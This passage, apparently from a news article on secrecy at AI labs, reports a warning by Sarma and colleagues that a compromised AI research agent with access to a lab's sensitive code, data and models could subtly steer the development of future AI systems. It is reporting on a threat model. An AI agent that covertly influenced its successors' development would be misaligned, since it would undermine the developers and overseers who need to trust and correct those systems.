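The secrecy matters more as AI does more of the research. Research agents have access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who compromised one could subtly influence the development of future systems. The three unreleased models in METR's data were more advanced than any the public had seen, and Anthropic's staff were already using internal models to develop the next ones.
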